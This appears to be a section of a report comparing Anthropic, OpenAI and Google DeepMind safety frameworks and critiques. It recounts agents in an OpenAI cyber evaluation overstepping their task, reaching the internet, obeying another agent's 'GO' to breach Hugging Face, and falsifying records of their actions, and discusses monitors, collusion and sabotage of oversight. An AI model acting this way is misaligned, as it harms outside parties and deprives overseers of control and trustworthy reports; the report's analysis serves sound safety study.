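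### GovAI's assessment of the change

Williams and Freund, who write in their own name, reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but later came to see it more positively. Their main concern is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and keeping it would have credibly signalled that the danger was serious. A report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies deployment will get much less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

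In their view, though, Anthropic had only three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered something else. They prefer the last option, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and that it now promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar.

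This is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty but a weaker defence of the original theory. If a developer founded on caution cannot hold back alone, competition limits how far the race to the top can go. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, from CAIS's newsletter, describes the reverse process, in which looser commitments speed up development and the faster pace gives everyone a reason to loosen further. Williams and Freund argue that if only collective action can fix this problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

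Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the more basic objection that the policy has always focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from current models, such as everyday chatbot errors. Anthropic says it deals with other harms through separate policies, so her criticism applies more to the company's priorities than to the RSP's wording.

### What its interpretability research has yielded

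Research is the other half of Anthropic's case for being at the frontier. One of its best-known research areas is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In the *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Jack Lindsey explains that the team is shifting from trying to explain networks fully, which has proved difficult, to safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

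This partly supports the argument for building at the frontier, because running monitors on widely used models requires access that few outsiders have. But the underlying science requires less access. CAIS used downloadable models to find and shift a model's internal representation of honesty. The 18-month target also suggests that the team does not expect to have time for a complete explanation before it needs results.

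### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS released a signed public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to build it first, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It says Anthropic uses its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

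It had more than 1,000 signatories within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Campaigners for a halt to AI development signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate it. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and several other heads of technology companies also signed. The list shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread among people who otherwise disagree, but many of them work in fields far from AI, so their signatures add little evidence for particular charges.

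The charge about self-improvement has a factual basis. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that CAIS says Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. In October, Calvin had already criticised Anthropic's heavy spending on computing for AI research and pointed to its figure that Claude leads 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei called this ordinary business that predated his proposal to slow the frontier. That explains the timing, but not why a company that fears runaway self-improvement automates so much of its own research. In November, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which would apply to Anthropic as well as its rivals.

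Version 3.0 supports the charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but it is unfair to say the company did so quietly. On the day the policy took effect, Anthropic published the new text, its reasons and a list of what had not worked. "Quietly" better describes the earlier broadening of the escape clause, because far fewer people noticed it.

The charge about lobbying rests largely on a draft federal bill that leaked in October. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). The bill would also have overridden significant parts of state law. Safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the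 draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

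The rest of its lobbying record is mixed. Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, a much weaker bill that became law. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 when supporting regulation was politically risky. Anthropic has also disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to require independent risk assessments every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. A company that only wanted light rules would probably have stayed with its rivals. But the leaked bill is still strong evidence that Anthropic was willing to accept rules that many safety advocates thought worse than existing state law.

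### Replies and Soares's argument

Amodei had answered many of these points a month before the statement, in his reply to Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a cost to Anthropic. Besides the Mythos delay and SB 53, they include strict biological safeguards, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. He defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility and accepted that Anthropic had handled the draft bill badly. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, agrees that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions.

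Part of the dispute is about what "safe" means. Anthropic's defenders usually compare it with other developers. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that, after Coxon resigned, a spokesperson said Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The statement's signatories judge Anthropic against a fixed standard. Anthropic could be the most careful frontier developer and still fall short of that standard. Its own policy allows for this possibility, because a Risk Report must say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

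Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, signed the statement but also makes a separate argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, which he wrote as So8res (2026). He is not sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He objects that Amodei avoids the subject. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in a September interview whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to whether Coxon's criticism was mainly about Anthropic.

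Soares judges Anthropic by whether it uses its influence to end the race, and he does not consider strong safeguards enough. By this test, the draft bill counts against Anthropic. Amodei's November essay counts in its favour, because he calls for laws that would slow every frontier developer and says that Anthropic has begun to follow similar principles voluntarily. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. That promise is hard to reconcile with version 3.0, in which Anthropic argues that a developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe.

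## OpenAI, gradual release and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, relies heavily on *iterative deployment*. It releases systems in steps, watches how they fail in use, and tries to fix the faults before the next release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, credits this practice with improving the company's safeguards. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, recommends that governments take a similar approach by agreeing on basic safeguards now, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as AI becomes more capable.

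### What gradual release assumes

A company can't foresee everything that people will do with a model. Millions of users will find faults that the company's testers miss, and it is better to discover those faults in a weaker model than in a stronger one.

For example, OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks with each launch since February 2026, when it released its first model with what it calls High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, while the later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to people who defend computer systems.

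Gradual release works only if a new model's faults do limited damage and the developer notices them and can fix them before it releases something more powerful. Jailbreaks mostly meet these conditions. A single one usually does little harm, it happens on servers that OpenAI can monitor, and the company can often block it soon afterwards. An engineered virus would probably meet none of them. Gradual release also teaches a developer little about dangers that arise before any release.

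### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has a safety framework for harms too severe to learn about by experience. OpenAI (2025) says the framework is based partly on iterative deployment, but its rules cover what must happen before a release. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise it, but its *Safety* news page listed no new version between 7 October and 9 November.

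The framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if such harm is plausible, measurable, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three capabilities currently qualify:

| Capability | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known weapons | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
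| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack from only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

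A model with High capability needs strong security during development. If the capability is in biology or cybersecurity, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before release. For High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards also during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

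OpenAI first runs automated tests to look for signs that a model has crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and the planned safeguards, and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI can also ask outside experts to test a model or its safeguards, but it decides when that is necessary.

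The clause on competitors lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause is somewhat narrower than Anthropic's escape clause at the time, which also applied when a rival was about to pass a threshold. But it still links OpenAI's standards to those of a less careful company. If a rival's filter stopped half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle accept one that stopped slightly more than half, as long as it judged that overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase.

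*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal use but calls the High standard "super vague". The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is a reasonable aim for any dangerous model but gives little detail about what a model at the High level needs. The criticism is fair because OpenAI decides both what counts as sufficient and whether its safeguards meet that standard.

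### Superalignment and what replaced it

OpenAI also plans to have AI systems do much of the research on keeping AI safe. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, test whether it was trustworthy, and then use large amounts of computing power to have it work on aligning far more capable systems.

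In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its work across other research groups. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

OpenAI kept its plan to automate research after the team ended. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of an intern-level automated research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. These targets cover AI research in general, so the same systems could speed up work on capabilities as well as alignment. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company described in September how AI was already speeding up its research. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers of this acceleration and called for a voluntary slowdown and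 mandatory safety rules.

The clearest uses of AI models in safety work so far are monitoring and security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated investigators that examine other models' actions and reasoning. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

How much AI systems can help with alignment research depends largely on whether people can check that research more easily than they can do it. Testing an AI system's proposal for blocking a known jailbreak is fairly easy, but checking its argument that a more capable successor has no hidden goals is much harder, especially if the system itself might also be misaligned.

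The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the group responsible for addressing the most severe risks, in July (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says the team remains.

### What the agents did

The two detailed accounts of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026 are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

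The agents were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it used fewer safeguards than it does for public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. An internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release carried out most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

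Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not offer a way in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Stuck agents rarely gave up. They exchanged messages through a shared software service, found a way onto the internet, and began to work together.

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One paused because it had no permission to harm a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part. Vaid's later experiments similarly found that agents tended to follow others' misconduct when it seemed to have approval.

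The two accounts differ slightly on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI says a main aim was to look up solutions online, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring software worked. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the flags, but they wrongly assumed the software would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not raise their scores.

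Agents also researched how to change the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a bad sign for safeguards that rely on those records.

### How OpenAI noticed and what harm resulted

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
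| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity causes an outage. The security team goes on to rebuild the service, which also erases the messages, and testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board and regain internet access |
| 10–12 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
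| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and says so publicly |

The leaders who responded to the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how important the communication was. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* credits OpenAI's security team with finding the unusual activity on its side and Hugging Face's team with detecting and stopping the attack. But OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

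The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* adds that the agents used four accounts on four other public services. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

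METR's report is better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI chose the period METR investigated and could remove non-public information, though METR says the company made no important redactions beyond those noted in the report. The investigation did not cover the earlier training runs or OpenAI's own response. METR also had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Automated alignment research faces the same difficulty, because the amount of work that makes people need AI also makes it hard for them to check everything the AI does.

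### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI isolated the internal model's weights and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the reward-based part of post-training. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, separated its test machines more strictly from one another and from the internet, and began to reward agents for reporting that a task was impossible or stopping safely.

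OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The Superalignment pledge was also 20%, but of all the computing power OpenAI had secured, which was probably a much larger amount.

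In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains models offline, automatically stops a job if a model reaches the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

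### A small failure or a danger before release

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It fits the company's strategy well because the attack did limited damage and OpenAI learned from it before releasing a more capable model. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of trials, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

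That is evidence of improvement, though the test closely resembles the failure OpenAI was trying to fix. On CheatBench, Astra still cheated often unless its instructions prohibited it. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was also better at respecting explicit restrictions. These results suggest that OpenAI has made more progress on getting agents to respect explicit limits than limits they have to infer.

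The other reading is that the danger arose during OpenAI's own tests, which gradual release does not cover. The main model was never going to be released, and no customer had used it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that the safeguards around ChatGPT can make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely in its tests. The first estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had already used hindsight to improve its monitoring. But if these figures are even roughly right, OpenAI had much of the protection it needed and had not applied it to the tests, where it was deliberately looking for dangerous abilities.

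Both readings are partly right. OpenAI could correct many of the faults, but it did not notice them for weeks, and the harm may have been small mainly because the agents were pursuing a better score. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done much more damage. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions. Learning from failures can still help, but developers have to apply it to each stage of training and internal testing, where outsiders see much less.

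The incident also tested OpenAI's promise to halt development. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have already crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI instead named Astra as the first Critical model, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after deciding that Astra might have reached it, OpenAI was still promising an update, while some of Astra's training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI kept its promise to halt development only if those controls count as a specified Critical standard, and the framework leaves that decision to OpenAI.

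The thresholds may also be hard to apply to groups of agents. METR found that agents working together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. A test of one agent at a time could therefore rate a model below Critical even if a thousand copies, sharing what they learned, could carry out a Critical attack.

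## Google DeepMind's technical plan for safe AGI

OpenAI's gradual release depends on finding faults while they do little damage. Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Google's Gemini models, accepts that approach for most risks but not for the worst. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the laboratory's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue that developers cannot wait until they observe "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity, before they act. Scientists on the Manhattan Project faced a similar problem. Some worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation.

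The plan covers AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new dangers of superintelligence for later. Shah and colleagues say it resembles an earlier plan from Anthropic but puts more weight on training, monitoring and security. Unlike OpenAI, they see automated alignment research as a way to speed up the work rather than as its main aim.

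### Four areas of risk

| Area | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system does something it knows its developer did not intend | It gives a convincing answer that it knows is wrong |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance |
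| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Society gradually hands control to AI |

The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment because both involve an adversary, either the user or the AI, that may look for ways around the safeguards. Mistakes involve no adversary, so Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most of the severe ones. Developers can test systems, release them in stages and add automatic checks that block unsafe actions. Structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone.

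Real incidents can belong to more than one area. The attack on Hugging Face was at least partly a case of misalignment, since many agents recognised that it was outside their task. But the agents also assigned each other work and encouraged each other, which is closer to a structural risk. Making each model safer would help in such cases but might not be enough.

### What the plan assumes

The plan depends on five assumptions about how AI will develop:

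| Assumption | How it shapes the plan |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using the present approach, based on more computing power, more data and better algorithms | Focus on safeguards that fit current training methods |
| AI will not stop at human level | Use AI to help people supervise AI |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Prefer methods that developers could apply at short notice |
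| AI may speed up AI research | Be ready to give AI more of the safety research |
| Capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps | Test safeguards on each generation and prepare for the next few |

Some of these assumptions could be wrong without much danger. If AI stopped at human level, people could keep judging its work themselves. If powerful AI took decades to arrive, the main drawback would be that Google DeepMind had put less into slower research that might have given stronger guarantees. If AI did not speed up research, everyone would have more time.

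The first assumption can fail in two ways. If the current approach stops producing progress, much of the plan becomes less relevant, but so does the danger it addresses. If a different approach replaces the current one, Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally rethink the plan.

The last assumption, which matters most, is about how capabilities grow with computing power and research effort, not how fast they grow over time. If each doubling of computing power brings a modest improvement, the assumption still holds when automated research achieves ten doublings in a year, but people then have about five weeks to study each step. The plan therefore needs safety research to speed up too. Shah and colleagues expect AI to help safety and capabilities research about equally at first, because both involve tasks such as running experiments, but they say the longer-term balance is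 hard to predict.

If capabilities did jump, risks the plan postponed could arrive before anyone had prepared for them. One is goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it learns during use. Shah and colleagues set it aside partly because models were poor at picking up new skills, and they cited the reasoning test ARC-AGI as a way to measure this. On the test's second version, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The higher score weakens one reason for postponing work on goal drift, though it doesn't show that goals drift.

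### Defences against misuse

A developer first tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and then tries to defeat them. An outside attacker may try much harder than the developer's own testers, so Shah and colleagues suggest giving testers an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They also want the testers to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, who may overlook the same weaknesses in testing that they missed in building.

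Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one safeguard. Removing the dangerous knowledge would be better, but Shah and colleagues say that researchers have not yet managed this reliably and that it may damage useful abilities too much. CAIS's unlearning experiments, for example, also removed much of the models' knowledge of introductory virology.

The plan adds three further defences:

- Restricted access limits dangerous capabilities to approved users and purposes. In September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public at first, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).
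- Monitoring looks for people who are trying to reach those capabilities. Software can estimate how likely a request is to be harmful, or examine the model's internal activity, and staff can check samples by hand.
- Security keeps attackers from stealing the model's weights, which would let them remove the other safeguards. One measure is to reduce the number of employees who can access the weights without anyone else's approval.

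These defences work best when dangerous capabilities exist only in a few large models. If an attacker could get the same capabilities by combining several simple components, protecting one component would achieve little, because the attacker could rebuild it.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google puts the misuse defences into practice through its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. Version 3.0 followed in September 2025, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called the company's most comprehensive approach yet. The newest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page is 3.1, from April 2026.

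Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google added no safeguards. Each has a recommended security level, based on a scale from RAND:

| Critical capability | Threshold | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected severe harm | 2+ |
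| Cyberattacks | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to do the same | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | 2+ |
| Faster AI research | Has already sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 |
| Automated AI research | Can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

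Level 2+ is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google accepts that states might want a model that is good at hacking, but says stronger security would slow innovation too much and that automated defences could limit the damage from a theft.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm. One level applies when a model understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google must then assess the risk periodically, including from high-risk internal uses.

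A model reaches the threshold for faster AI research only after the acceleration has happened, so Google sets earlier "alert thresholds" to get some warning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI was automating some parts of it.

Like OpenAI's framework, Google's takes competitors into account. Google can treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, which OpenAI's clause does not allow. Google requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before public release and before high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research, but not before further development. It is unclear whether Google's definition of high-risk use would cover a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

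*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes the new thresholds and the higher security standard but calls the framework's governance section thin. That section is a single paragraph, and Google largely judges its own compliance. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* says an internal Launch Review forum approves model releases.

Google has also faced criticism for releasing safety information late and with too little detail. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused it of "a troubling breach of trust" over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They also objected that the first document it released had no substantive detail about outside testing. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and others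 had tested the model. The report on Gemini 4 Argon is far more detailed, with more than 90 pages and separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

### Amplified oversight and debate

Training an aligned model requires someone to tell good behaviour from bad, which becomes difficult once the model knows more than the people judging it. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played an unusual move in the board game Go, for example, an ordinary player could not tell whether it was brilliant or a blunder. *Amplified oversight* uses AI to help people judge such behaviour, ideally as well as they would if they understood all of the model's reasons and had unlimited time to think.

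Debate is one method. Suppose a company wants to know whether a 10,000-line program contains a back door, a hidden way for an attacker to get in. One copy of a model argues that the program is safe, and another argues that it isn't. The second copy points to a line that accepts a secret password. The first replies that the line runs only during testing. A person checks that claim, which requires understanding the disputed line but not the whole program, and picks a winner. Training then rewards the winning copy.

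Suppose the judge, working alone, would find a real back door 10% of the time. If the opposing model finds it 90% of the time, and the judge understands the explanation in 80% of those cases, the judge catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of back doors. But the opposing model might also persuade the judge that a harmless line is dangerous. Debate helps only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones, which people can test by experiment.

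Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about long texts. Two AI debaters who could read the text argued for different answers before a judge who could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. However, these judges were limited more by missing information than by lack of ability, and a debater could supply that information by quoting the text.

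Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks that year, including mathematics and coding, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate worked better than having a single AI adviser argue for an answer assigned at random. It also worked better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. On other tasks, debate had mixed results compared with the judge alone. These findings are weaker support for the plan, because a person supervising a more capable AI may have all the relevant information and still not understand it.

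Good judgements during training are also not enough if the model later faces situations that training did not cover, as happened with the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place. Shah and colleagues therefore want developers to search for situations in which a model fails and train on those too. In case training still produces a misaligned model, the plan adds a second line of defence that treats the model like an untrusted employee and limits the harm it can do.

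### Joining the parts in a safety case

A safety case would combine the results of this work into one argument. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of argument about misalignment:

| Argument | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model could not cause severe harm even if it tried | Capability tests | May soon stop being true |
| People would notice harmful actions and stop them in time | Tests in which a model deliberately tries to get past the safeguards | AI monitors might cooperate with the model they watch |
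| Training gave the model the intended goal | Amplified oversight and training on varied situations | Hard to show that training covered enough situations |
| Analysis of the finished model shows that its outputs are safe | Interpretability research | Still far from possible |

Google's framework requires a safety case before public release once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. For the two AI research levels, it also requires one for high-risk internal use.

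Google DeepMind has published a case of the first kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and could conceal its actions as effectively as the most skilled humans. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review of this argument that took about four person-months. The reviewers praise the argument's clarity and Google DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, but they doubt that severe harm requires such skilled concealment. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders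 in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both happened without any concealment, because ordinary checks failed to stop a change that reached an important system.

The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that Barrett and colleagues use as a threshold for severe harm. Google DeepMind may have had much larger disasters in mind, but its safety case doesn't define severe harm, which makes the claim hard to test. The CrowdStrike failure also suggests that the plan may be too confident about leaving mistakes to ordinary engineering.

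Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the case had influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a sound case of this kind would eventually stop being valid, because it relies on models lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to give models some of those abilities. One is the ability to understand their own situation, which usually makes models more useful.

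Updating such cases could take a lot of work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, describes six months of analysis that drew on information from hundreds of people. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra less than two months apart, so a developer releasing models at that pace would need a much faster method.

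### If progress is sudden or models mislead their overseers

A sudden jump in capabilities could make several parts of the plan fail together. Tests on the previous model would be weak evidence about the new one, and the people and AI systems supervising it might be far less capable than it is. Shah and colleagues think a human overseer with AI help can supervise a moderately more capable system, but they do not claim this for superintelligence. They hope that by then each aligned generation of AI will help to align the next. That requires models that really try to do the work well. Even if tight controls kept a misaligned model from causing a disaster directly, it might still sabotage alignment research in ways that people could not detect.

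Models might also learn to mislead their overseers without any sudden jump. Debate is meant to prevent this by rewarding one model for exposing another's errors. But two copies of the same model would probably share any hidden goal, and they might do better by protecting each other. Training with monitors could also teach a model to hide bad behaviour from them instead of stopping it. All these problems could be harder to detect if models recognise when they are being tested.

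Shah and colleagues describe their plan as a research agenda with many open problems. For example, researchers can measure how hard it is to break a safeguard, but they need better ways to relate that to the overall risk. Shah and colleagues also say governance is at least as important as the technical work, because someone who fails to misuse a well-protected model can switch to a less protected one.

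## LawZero, ARIA and designs meant to carry a guarantee

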